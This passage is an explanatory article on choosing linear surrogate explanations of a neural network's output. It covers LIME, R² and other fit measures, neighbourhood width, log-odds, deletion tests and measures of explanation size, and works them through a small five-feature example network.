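# Choosing among linear explanations of a neural network's output by fit and sparsity

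## What is a linear explanation of a neural network's output?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or an encoded text, and returns one or more numbers. It computes the output through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear operations. Training sets the multipliers, and a large network has billions of them. Anyone with access to a network can give it an input and read the output, but they can learn almost nothing from reading the multipliers.

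A linear explanation, or linear surrogate, leaves the inside of the network alone and approximates its output with a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

Each z is an interpretable feature, a property of the input that a person can understand, such as whether an email contains the word "prize". Each weight w is the amount by which the prediction changes when its feature increases by one and the others stay fixed. The intercept w₀ is the prediction when every feature is zero. For example, a network might score emails for spam between 0 and 1, and an explanation of it might have an intercept of 0.1, a weight of 0.6 on "prize" and a weight of 0.2 on "click". For an email with both words, the explanation predicts 0.9. If the network's output is 0.95, the residual, which is the gap between the output and the prediction, is 0.05.

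Analysts usually choose the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals over a given set of inputs. Legendre first published the method and Gauss later justified it, according to the history in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Squaring gives large residuals more influence, so one residual of 4 adds as much to the sum as sixteen residuals of 1. In most uses of regression the outputs are measurements of the world, which are scarce, but here they come from the network, so an analyst can get another data point by running it again. Each such run is called a query.

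### From queries to weights

Methods for explaining a single output this way mostly follow the steps that Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) set out in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. The method gathers inputs, gets the network's outputs for them, optionally weights the inputs by how close they are to the one of interest, and fits a simple model. Someone has to choose the features before these steps begin.

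The features can differ from the network's own inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) stressed this in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known method of this kind. A text classifier may run on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader, while its explanation uses the presence or absence of the words. For photographs, they used patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which the analyst can keep or grey out. The choice of features limits what the explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches will show why, because the tone is in all of them. For text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use whole sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, arguing that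 a word or word fragment is ambiguous by itself. Their explainer is a small network rather than a regression, but a linear explanation could use the same units.

To explain a classifier's output for one text, LIME makes variations of the text by deleting words at random. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", and a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is spam. (The classifier is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions, but the procedure is the same for a neural network.) In the five variations that Molnar prints, the probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is kept and 0.17 whenever it is deleted. The fitted explanation accordingly has a large weight on "channel!" and a weight of zero on "visit" and on the smiley.

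Deleting words works less well when the meaning depends on several of them together. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that for tasks such as spotting toxic language or judging grammar, masking single words often destroys the structure that the explanation is supposed to capture. Its method uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, so that the queries resemble what a person might write.

The analyst then runs the network on every chosen input and records the outputs. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class at a time. The time needed depends on the model. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

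If the explanation is about one input, queries closer to that input should count for more. In Molnar's example, a query's weight is the share of the original words it keeps, so losing one word out of seven gives 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. Ribeiro and colleagues used exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. Least squares then minimises the sum of the squared residuals, each multiplied by its query's nearness weight. These nearness weights are separate from the feature weights that make up the explanation.

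After fitting, the analyst can check fidelity, which is how closely the explanation's predictions match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The common measure is R², the share of the variance in those outputs that the explanation reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared residual to the variance of the outputs. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation that always predicts the average output.

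Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, carried out the procedure on two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Every prompt ended in the sum "3+2=". Before it, they put one of seven short instructions, or none, and any combination of ten solved sums, five right and five wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. For each prompt they recorded the probability of "5" as the next token, divided by its probability after the bare question. The regression had 17 features, one per piece of text. For Mistral the intercept was 1.604 and the weight on the false example "2+2=3" was −0.586, so including that example lowers the predicted ratio by 0.586. The adjusted R², which penalizes each extra weight, was 0.72 for Mistral and 0.76 for GPT-OSS.

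### One output or the whole function

An explanation of one output is local because it describes how the network behaves around a single input, while an explanation of the whole function is global. The YouTube example is local, since every query is a damaged copy of one comment. The prompt regression is global over the 8,192 prompts that its authors defined, since it covers all of them with equal weight.

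Local and global explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature may matter a great deal overall and hardly at all near a given input, or the other way round. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then drew circles of different sizes around one point. In each circle they sampled 2,000 inputs and fitted a logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes/no outputs. The weight on the first feature was positive in the widest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where the regression also matched the network better.

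Local explanations are attractive because a small region usually allows a closer fit with the same number of features. But Poyiadzi and colleagues, who call the extent of the region coverage, point out that a simple, accurate model of a tiny region would probably not be of much use. There is also no good rule for how large the region should be. For data in tables, LIME's Python software sets the width of the neighbourhood to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from, and shows that changing the width alone can reverse an explanation. A local explanation should at least come with a statement of its neighbourhood and its fit there, as Yao and colleagues recommend.

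### The network's outputs or the true answers

A linear explanation is a linear regression fitted to the network's outputs. It is easy to confuse with a regression fitted to the true answers, since the two can have the same features and form. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted both to data on medical insurance costs. The neural network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear regression fitted to the true costs had an R² of 0.78. A linear regression fitted to the network's outputs predicted those outputs with an R² of 0.92, but the true costs with an R² of only 0.67.

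That last figure is roughly what one should expect. Least squares fits the ordinary regression to costs and the explanation to the network's output. On the data used for fitting, no linear model with the same features can predict costs better than the ordinary regression. Eshbaugh's result does show that one cannot infer from an explanation's close match to the network that it describes how insurance costs work. If the network makes a systematic mistake, a good explanation of the network will reproduce it, which is useful to an analyst who wants to catch the mistake.

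The distinction between fidelity and accuracy is older than LIME. In the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik built decision trees by querying trained networks and reported the two measures separately. On a heart-disease dataset, their tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis in 81.8%.

### Misfit plus complexity

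Craven and Shavlik also faced the problem of size. They remarked that for some tasks only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity, and a very large tree is hard to read, so they limited theirs to 15 internal nodes. For linear explanations, the classic early statement of the choice is the objective that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote down for LIME:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

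Here f is the network, x is the input whose output needs explaining, and G is the family of permitted explanations, for instance all linear ones. πₓ weights points by their nearness to x. L is the misfit, which for linear explanations is the weighted sum of squared residuals. Ω is the explanation's complexity, such as its number of non-zero weights. The best explanation is the one in G with the lowest sum of L and Ω.

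Despite its form, this objective does not in practice determine how much misfit a person should accept for one fewer feature. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for any explanation with at most K words and to infinity for any with more, so minimizing the objective means finding the closest fit that uses no more than K features. Their procedure, K-Lasso, selects K features with the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes some weights to exactly zero) and then refits the weights of those K features by plain least squares.

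They held K constant, using 10 in their simulated experiments and 6 when they asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, or differ from one input to the next, but left exploring other values to future work. Molnar treats the need to fix the complexity in advance as only a small complaint, because the user always has to choose a compromise between fidelity and sparsity (using few features) anyway. That is fair, but it doesn't help the user decide what that compromise should be.

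When Lauziere and colleagues allowed combinations of up to four solved sums to count as features, adjusted R² rose from 0.72 to 0.85 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.80 for GPT-OSS, but the explanations grew from 17 terms to 126 and 200, respectively. Few people would want to read 200 terms for a gain of 0.04 in adjusted R², though someone looking for interactions between the sums might.

### The example network

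A much smaller network, with numbers that anyone can check by hand, makes the choice easier to study. The example network has five features, z₁ to z₅. Each is either +1 or −1, which could stand for the presence or absence of five words, and all 32 combinations are equally likely. Its output is

f(z) = 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅ + z₁z₂

A small neural network with four units can compute this function exactly. Each unit applies the standard function r, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The first five terms have sum S, which equals r(S) − r(−S). The last term, z₁z₂, equals r(z₁ + z₂) + r(−z₁ − z₂) − 1, since both are 1 when z₁ and z₂ agree and −1 when they differ.

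A weighted sum of the five features can reproduce every part of the output except the product z₁z₂. With every feature at +1, flipping z₁ to −1 lowers the output from 8.6 to −1.4, a drop of 10. If z₂ is −1 instead, the same flip lowers the output from 2.6 to −3.4, a drop of 6. Since a flip moves z₁ by two units, its effect per unit is 5 when z₂ = +1 and 3 when z₂ = −1. A local explanation that counts only the inputs with z₂ = +1 would give z₁ a weight of 5 and match the network perfectly on those inputs. A global explanation has to use the average weight, 4, for all inputs.

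The candidates below are all global and contain no product terms. To find their R², start with the variance of the output. The average output is zero, so the variance is the average of f². Multiplying out f² gives two sorts of terms. The squares are simple, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, so 4z₁ contributes 16, 2z₂ contributes 4, and so on. The cross terms vanish on average. For example, 4z₁ times 2z₂ is 8z₁z₂, which is +8 as often as −8, and 4z₁ times z₁z₂ is 4z₂, which also averages to zero. What remains is

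16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 1 = 22.26

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that every function of equally likely ±1 features is a unique weighted sum of products of distinct features, and that its variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term.

Because of the same cancellation, least squares can choose each weight separately. If an explanation gives z₁ a weight of w, z₁ adds (4 − w)² to the mean squared residual, whatever the other weights are. The best weight is therefore 4, and leaving z₁ out adds 16. Leaving out z₂ adds 4, z₃ adds 1, z₄ adds 0.25 and z₅ adds 0.01. The missing product term adds 1 in every case. So the best explanation of each size keeps the features with the largest coefficients. This rule can fail when features are correlated, as real ones usually are.

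| Size (number of features) | Best linear explanation | Residual variance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4z₁ | 6.26 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 4z₁ + 2z₂ | 2.26 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ | 1.26 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ | 1.01 | 0.955 |
| 5 | 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅ | 1.00 | 0.955 |

At size 2, for example, the residual variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 1 = 2.26, and R² is 1 − 2.26/22.26 = 0.898. At size 5, the residual variance of 1.00 comes entirely from the product term, so more queries would not reduce it.

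The second feature raises R² by about 0.18, the third by 0.045, the fourth by 0.011, and the fifth by 0.0004, which is too little to show in the table. Each one improves the fit, so someone who cares only about fit has to use all five. Stopping at z₁ gives the shortest explanation but misses more than a quarter of the variance. Which of the five explanations should someone use to understand this network?

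## How well does an explanation fit the network?

Choosing among the five explanations requires a measure of fit, and the common measures do not always agree. Suppose an analyst tests an explanation on n inputs, where the network's outputs are f₁, …, fₙ and the explanation's predictions are g₁, …, gₙ. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)²

Its square root, RMSE, is in the same units as the output. In the example network, the MSE of 2.26 for 4z₁ + 2z₂ gives an RMSE of about 1.5, on an output that runs from −6.6 to 8.6. With f̄ for the average output, the formula for R² is

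R² = 1 − Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

On one set of inputs, the denominator of R² is the same for every explanation, so MSE and R² rank the candidates in the same order. R² has no lower limit. For example, 9z₁ has the right feature and sign, but its weight is so large that the MSE is (4 − 9)² + 6.26 = 31.26 and R² is −0.40, which is worse than always predicting zero. Least squares with an intercept can't give a negative R² on the data used for fitting, but other procedures can. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the lasso as their baseline for explaining language models, noting that SHAP values, which divide an output among the features by a rule from game theory, had given a negative R² in earlier tests.

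MSE and R² can rank two methods differently when averaged over several explained cases. For example, the output might have a variance of 1 in one case and 0.01 in another. One method has squared errors of 0.1 and 0.01 in these cases, and another has 0.3 and 0.001. The first method has the lower average error (0.055 against 0.15), but the second has the higher average R² (0.80 against 0.45), because R² divides the error by the output's variance, which gives small errors more weight where the output barely varies. Averaging R² over all test cases is still normal practice. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for instance, does this when applying LIME to models of energy use.

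### Nearness weights and ranks

A local explanation should fit best near the input it explains, so its R² can use the same nearness weights πᵢ as the regression:

weighted R² = 1 − Σ πᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ πᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average. Weighting can reverse a ranking. Take the input where every feature is +1, and divide a query's weight by 4 for each feature that differs from it. (This is the formula from Ribeiro and colleagues with σ ≈ 0.85, if D² is the number of flipped features.) Compare two explanations:

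- global: 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅
- local: 5z₁ + 3z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅ − 1

The global explanation lacks the product z₁z₂, so it is always off by exactly 1 and its MSE is 1 under any weights. The local explanation is exact unless z₁ and z₂ are both −1, when it is off by 4. Those inputs are a quarter of the total, so its unweighted MSE is 4, but they have only 1/25 of the nearness weight, so its weighted MSE is 0.64. The global explanation therefore has the higher ordinary R² (0.955 against 0.820) but the lower weighted R² (0.948 against 0.966).

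Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors and looks only at order. Spearman's version sorts the outputs and the predictions separately and compares each input's position in the two lists. If dᵢ is the difference between the two positions and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *ContextCite* to evaluate explanations of which sentences in a document led a language model to a statement. They removed random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained, and correlated these sums with the probability that the model would still produce the statement. A rank measure suits this comparison because some of the rival methods produced scores, such as attention weights, that are not in units of the output.

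Rank correlation can't detect weights of the wrong size. Halving every weight in the global explanation leaves its predictions in the same order, so ρ stays at 0.99, but R² drops from 0.955 to 0.716. Compared with this halved explanation, the one-feature explanation 4z₁ has a slightly higher R² (0.719) but a much lower ρ (0.87). Rank correlation is the better measure when an explanation is used to predict which of two emails will get the higher spam score, while R² or RMSE is better when it is used to predict the score itself.

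### What happens as the neighbourhood shrinks

The R² of a local explanation is not directly comparable to that of a global explanation, or of a local explanation of another input, because each R² divides by the variance of the output in its own region. The table gives the best one-feature explanation of the example network on three sets of inputs, each inside the one before.

| Inputs | Best one-feature explanation | Variance of output | MSE | R² |
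|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 4z₁ | 22.26 | 6.26 | 0.719 |
| The 16 with z₁ = +1 | 4 + 3z₂ | 10.26 | 1.26 | 0.877 |
| The 8 with z₁ = z₂ = +1 | 7 + z₃ | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.794 |

The error falls at each step. R² rises and then falls, because in the last step the variance shrinks even faster than the error.

Absolute error has the opposite weakness, since it tends to be low in a small region even when the explanation is poor. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the RMSE of LIME's predicted probabilities at several neighbourhood widths. For a neural network trained on wine data, RMSE was 0.811 at a width of 4, 0.262 at a width of 1 and 0.064 at a width of 0.1. If the network's output hardly changes in the narrowest neighbourhood, an explanation that gives every feature a weight of zero might do about as well there. RMSE doesn't always fall as the neighbourhood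 narrows, however. For a naive Bayes classifier on liver-patient data, it was 0.023 at a width of 4 and 0.449 at 0.3.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that LIME gave every feature a weight of zero at a width of 0.1. For the two wines whose results they plotted, R² never exceeded about 0.6 at any width. Narrow widths can fail, even though a smaller region should be easier to describe with a straight line, because LIME generates its queries without regard to the width and applies the nearness weights afterwards. When the width is tiny, almost all the weight falls on the original input, and one point isn't enough to tell what any feature does.

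Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, quantify this for images, where LIME's default width is 0.25. With 20 patches, a query that greys out half of them gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a query that greys out one gets about 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 random queries keep at least 19 patches. LIME's image version also penalizes the sum of the squared feature weights, and because the queries get so little weight, this penalty outweighs the fit to the data. On photographs from ImageNet, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

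In the example network, flipping z₁ when every feature is +1 lowers the output by 10. An explanation that ignores z₁ misses this drop, but at a width of 0.25 this adds only 10² × e⁻¹⁶, or about 0.00001, to its misfit. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, giving z₁ its correct local weight of 5 adds 25 to the penalty, so a weight of zero gives a much lower total of misfit and penalty.

One solution, from Tan and colleagues, is to draw nearby queries more often instead of drawing them uniformly and weighting them later. This doesn't change what LIME estimates, and it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 queries. At the default width, ordinary LIME's top features still varied greatly from run to run after 2,000 queries.

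Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME lets features take intermediate values, so a query might darken an image patch slightly instead of blacking it out. All queries lie within the chosen width and count equally. As the width goes to zero, the fitted weights approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, as long as the network is smooth at that point and the analyst doesn't cap the number of features. The four-unit example network also accepts intermediate values. Whenever z₁ + z₂ is positive, its output is exactly the local explanation above, 5z₁ + 3z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅ − 1. Fitting to queries close to the all-(+1) input would therefore recover those weights with an R² of 1.

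In Gaudel and colleagues' tests on AlexNet, an image network, with small photographs, the average R² was 0.84 for s-LIME and 0.55 for LIME. s-LIME had no advantage on another network, VGG16, with handwritten digits (0.56 against 0.57). These comparisons are hard to interpret because the two methods define the neighbourhood differently and each used the width that gave it the best average R². A test on a logistic regression that predicts reoffending is more convincing, because the researchers knew which features the model used. The s-LIME explanations included all of those features, and LIME's included 52% of them on average.

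This solution has limits. A random forest's output is a series of flat steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very narrow s-LIME explanation is empty again. s-LIME also doesn't apply to text, because a word is either present or absent, with no values in between.

The width also determines the scale at which an explanation describes the network, so explanations at different widths can differ and still both be correct. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built data in which three features decided which of six regions a point belonged to, and each region had its own rule based on three features. For a point in one region, LIME at its default width picked out the features that divide the regions. At a tenth of that width, it picked out the features in the local rule.

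Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing the width with the highest R², which they found also produced the explanations that best recovered the parts of the input a model used. For three inputs to one network, the best widths ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02, so using one width for all inputs would have been a poor choice. However, the region that a linear model fits best may not be the region someone wants explained.

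### Probabilities or log-odds

The regression can use a classifier's output as a probability p or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted log-odds because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum can take any value. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) follows them in fitting log-odds.

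The choice between log-odds and probability matters most when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which would suggest an emergency. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same 1.7 drop in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.15.

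Suppose that removing the other sign instead has the same effect, and that removing both lowers the log-odds to 1.1, a probability of 0.750. Each sign then adds 1.7 to the log-odds, so a linear explanation of the log-odds fits perfectly. A linear explanation of the same classifier's probabilities cannot be exact, because removing one sign lowers the probability by 0.046 and removing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.192. The best linear fit to the four probabilities has an R² of 0.84.

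Log-odds also have drawbacks. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is 2.3 in log-odds, more than the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, so a regression on log-odds gives it more weight even though few users would care about it. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so analysts have to cut the values off. Delaunay did so at 0.0001 and 0.9999.

### Deletion tests

R² checks predictions over many inputs. A deletion test takes one input, removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the change in output. Two common versions are

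comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without its top k features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k features of x)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the features that matter should lower the output, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features should preserve it. Sufficiency can be negative, as it often was for Delaunay's emergency notes, where keeping only the top words gave a higher probability than the full note because the filler words had been diluting the evidence.

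These tests use only the order of the weights. For the example network's all-(+1) input, 9z₁ and the best five-feature explanation both rank z₁ first. If removing a feature means setting it to −1, both get a drop of 10 for k = 1, although 9z₁ has an R² of −0.40 and the five-feature explanation has an R² of 0.955.

The two kinds of measure can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.9 if a text contains word a or word b (or both), plus 0.1 if it contains word c. Over the eight combinations, least squares gives

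0.225 + 0.45a + 0.45b + 0.1c

with an R² of 0.67. A simpler method, leave-one-out, scores each word by how much the output drops when only that word is missing. It gives a and b a score of zero, since either one can stand in for the other, and c a score of 0.1. Used as weights with the best intercept, these scores have an R² of 0.02. But at k = 1, leave-one-out wins the deletion test. Its top word is c, whose removal lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.9, while removing a or b changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is the best possible method at k = 1 by construction. At k = 2 the result flips, because the regression's ranking removes both a and b and the output falls to 0.1.

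Delaunay tested this kind of redundancy on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The models were instructed to flag a note if it contained any of three code words. Only 64% of leave-one-out's top three words were code words, while the top three from KernelSHAP, a weighted linear regression that estimates SHAP values, were always the code words. Comprehensiveness, averaged over values of k from 1% to 50% of the words, was 0.44 for leave-one-out and 0.62 for KernelSHAP. Averaging over several values of k avoids most of the problem at k = 1.

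The results of deletion tests also depend on the output scale. Delaunay fitted KernelSHAP to the probabilities and to the log-odds from the same queries. The log-odds fit had better comprehensiveness when measured in log-odds (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests), but there was no detectable difference in probabilities (p = 0.606). On one task, however, where the smallest model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the probability fit scored higher in both probabilities (0.563 against 0.497) and log-odds (4.99 against 4.81).

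R² is usually more informative than a deletion test for choosing among linear explanations, because the weights are supposed to measure how much each feature contributes, not just rank the features. A deletion test is reasonable for someone who only wants a short list of the features that matter most for one output.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of two explanations uses the same inputs, nearness weights, output scale and test sample for both. The inputs are the same only if features are removed in the same way. When Delaunay replaced words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, one method's comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, although the model and task were unchanged. If one explanation was fitted to probabilities and the other to log-odds, an analyst can convert the second one's predictions, g, to probabilities using 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and compute both errors on that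 scale.

An explanation should be tested on new queries, because it can overfit the queries it was built from. Shrestha and colleagues drew 50,000 test points from the same distribution around each input for every method. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 random deletions per text. Uniformly random deletions remove about half the words on average, so almost every test query for a 300-word film review is missing more than 100 words. A high R² on that sample is evidence about how the classifier treats badly damaged reviews. An analyst who wants to know what happens when one or two words change should test on queries with changes that small.

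## How is the size of an explanation counted, and how is the best one of each size found?

Ribeiro and colleagues measured the size of a LIME explanation by counting its non-zero weights. By this measure, the five candidates for the example network have sizes 1 to 5. The count ignores the intercept and the magnitude of the weights, so 0.1z₅ and 4z₁ each add 1 to the size.

The count also depends on how the analyst divides the input into features. The prompt regression by Lauziere and colleagues had 17 features, seven instructions and ten solved sums. Since a prompt contained at most one instruction, a reader could instead count the instruction as a single feature with eight possible values (including "none"), for a total of 11 features.

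### Weights, digits and degrees of freedom

Another measure of size is the sum of the absolute weights, which the lasso penalizes. It is easier to minimize than a count, but it is a poor measure of how much there is to read. The one-feature explanation 9z₁ has a sum of 9, while the best five-feature explanation has a sum of 7.6. The sum also depends on how the features are coded. If x is 1 for a present word and 0 for an absent one, then 4z₁ + 2z₂ becomes 8x₁ + 4x₂ − 6. The predictions are identical, but the sum rises from 6 to 12.

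A reader also has to take in the weights, and 4 is easier to remember than 3.972. Description length accounts for these digits by counting the bits (yes/no choices) needed to write an explanation down. There are 10 ways to choose three features out of five, so naming the features in 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. If each weight is a nonzero whole number from −9 to 9, it has 18 possible values and takes 4.2 bits, which brings the total to about 16 bits. The five-feature explanation needs one decimal place, which allows 198 values per weight, so its weights take 5 × 7.6 = 38 bits. That makes it 2.4 times as long as the three-feature explanation, although it has only 1.7 times as many features.

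However, description length doesn't exactly measure reading effort. Picking three features takes 3.3 bits when there are five candidates and 27 bits when there are 1,000, but the reader sees three features in both cases.

Extra digits in the weights usually improve the fit very little. In the example network, moving a weight by δ from its best value adds δ² to the MSE. Rounding to one decimal place moves a weight by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.0025 per feature, while the output's variance is 22.26. Rounding to whole numbers can remove features. The weight on z₅ goes from 0.1 to 0, and the weight on z₄ can go from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which add the same error, so an analyst who wants whole numbers might as well use the three-feature explanation.

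Statisticians also count degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a fitting method follows the random noise in its data. The formula adds up the covariances between each output and its fitted value, then divides by the variance of the noise. Least squares on k features chosen in advance has k degrees of freedom. A method that searches for its k features usually has more, because the search tends to pick features that happen to match the noise. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) shows this in a simulation with 30 features. Two methods that search and then fit by least squares had more degrees of freedom than selected features. The lasso's degrees of freedom equalled its expected number of selected features, because it also shrinks the weights. But a network that always returns the same output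 for a given input has no noise, so the formula would divide by zero.

### Counting the features behind a decision

Sometimes a person only wants to know why a network made one decision, such as turning down a loan. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, propose the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) for this purpose. It compares the input with a reference, such as a typical applicant who gets the opposite decision. There are two versions:

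- SEV− starts from the applicant and counts how many features have to take the reference's values before the decision flips.
- SEV+ starts from the reference and counts how many features have to take the applicant's values before the reference gets the applicant's decision.

In their example, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and finished high school. The reference, which is rated low risk, has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Changing the reference's loan amount to the applicant's is enough to make the rating high risk, so SEV+ is 1. Changing the applicant's loan amount to the reference's isn't enough to make the rating low risk. The applicant's housing or education must also be changed to match the reference's, so SEV− is 2.

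SEV+ and SEV− can be low even when a model uses many features. On German credit data, Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network that used up to 20 features. Its average SEV+ was 1.04 and its average SEV− was 1.58.

The same calculation works for the example network if the decision is whether the output is above zero. Let the input have every feature at +1 (output 8.6) and the reference have every feature at −1 (output −6.6). Flipping z₁ in the input lowers the output to −1.4, so SEV− is 1. Flipping z₁ in the reference only raises the output to −0.6, but flipping z₂ as well raises it to 5.4, so SEV+ is 2.

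SEV describes a decision of the network, so it can't replace the count of non-zero weights in a linear explanation. But it shows that explaining a decision can take fewer features than predicting an output. For example, the explanation 4z₁ has an R² of only 0.719, yet it gets the sign of the output right for 30 of the 32 inputs.

Changing the features with the largest weights first doesn't always flip a decision with the fewest changes. On data about reoffending, Sun and colleagues replaced features with their reference values in the order that LIME or SHAP ranked them. On average, they had to replace about half of the model's seven features to change the decision, more than SEV− required. SEV depends heavily on the reference and on which changes are allowed. When they ruled out changes to age and gender for a linear classifier on the same data, 34% of the decisions could not be flipped by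 any change to the remaining features.

### Is a product one feature?

All the error in the best five-feature explanation comes from the missing product z₁z₂. An analyst can add this product to the regression as a sixth candidate feature. The explanation is still a weighted sum, and the best weights of the five single features stay the same because the product is uncorrelated with them. The explanation 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂ omits only z₄ and z₅, so its residual variance is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 and its R² is 1 − 0.26/22.26 = 0.988.

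The best explanation with four single features has an R² of 0.955, so the product looks like a clear improvement at size 4. However, a product may be harder to understand than a single feature. In the explanation with the product, a reader has to know z₂ to work out the effect of z₁, which is 4 + z₂ per unit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists fewer features and fewer interactions separately among what makes a model easier to inspect. This is a reason to count a product as larger than a single feature, although it is unclear how much larger.

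One could count the terms, the different features that appear anywhere, or every mention of a feature:

| Explanation | Terms | Different features | Mentions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.943 |
| 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.955 |
| 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂ | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.988 |
| 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.955 |

The explanation with the product has size 4, 3 or 5, depending on how size is counted, and under every count it fits better than the single-feature explanation of the same size. So the choice of count doesn't matter much here. It matters more at three terms, where 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂ and 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ have the same R². Counting terms also gives them the same size, but most people would probably find the second easier to understand.

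The coding of the features also affects how readable a product is. If a word's presence and absence are coded as 1 and 0, x₁x₂ indicates whether two words are both present. If they are coded as +1 and −1, z₁z₂ indicates whether the words are both present or both absent, which is a less natural property of a text. Converting an explanation from one coding to the other can change its size, because the single term z₁z₂ becomes 4x₁x₂ − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which has three terms besides the constant.

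Products also make the search for a good explanation much larger. Five features have only 10 pairs, but a text with 100 different words has 4,950.

### Finding the best set of features

For a given size k, the best explanation is the one with the smallest squared error among all explanations with at most k non-zero weights. Statisticians call this problem best subset selection. For the example network, an analyst can compare coefficients, because the features are uncorrelated. When features are correlated, how much one reduces the error depends on which others are in the explanation, so in principle every combination needs checking. Hastie and colleagues give the example of choosing 8 features out of 100, which allows about 186 billion combinations.

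The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of features. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder note in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) that standard statistical software could not handle more than about 30 features.

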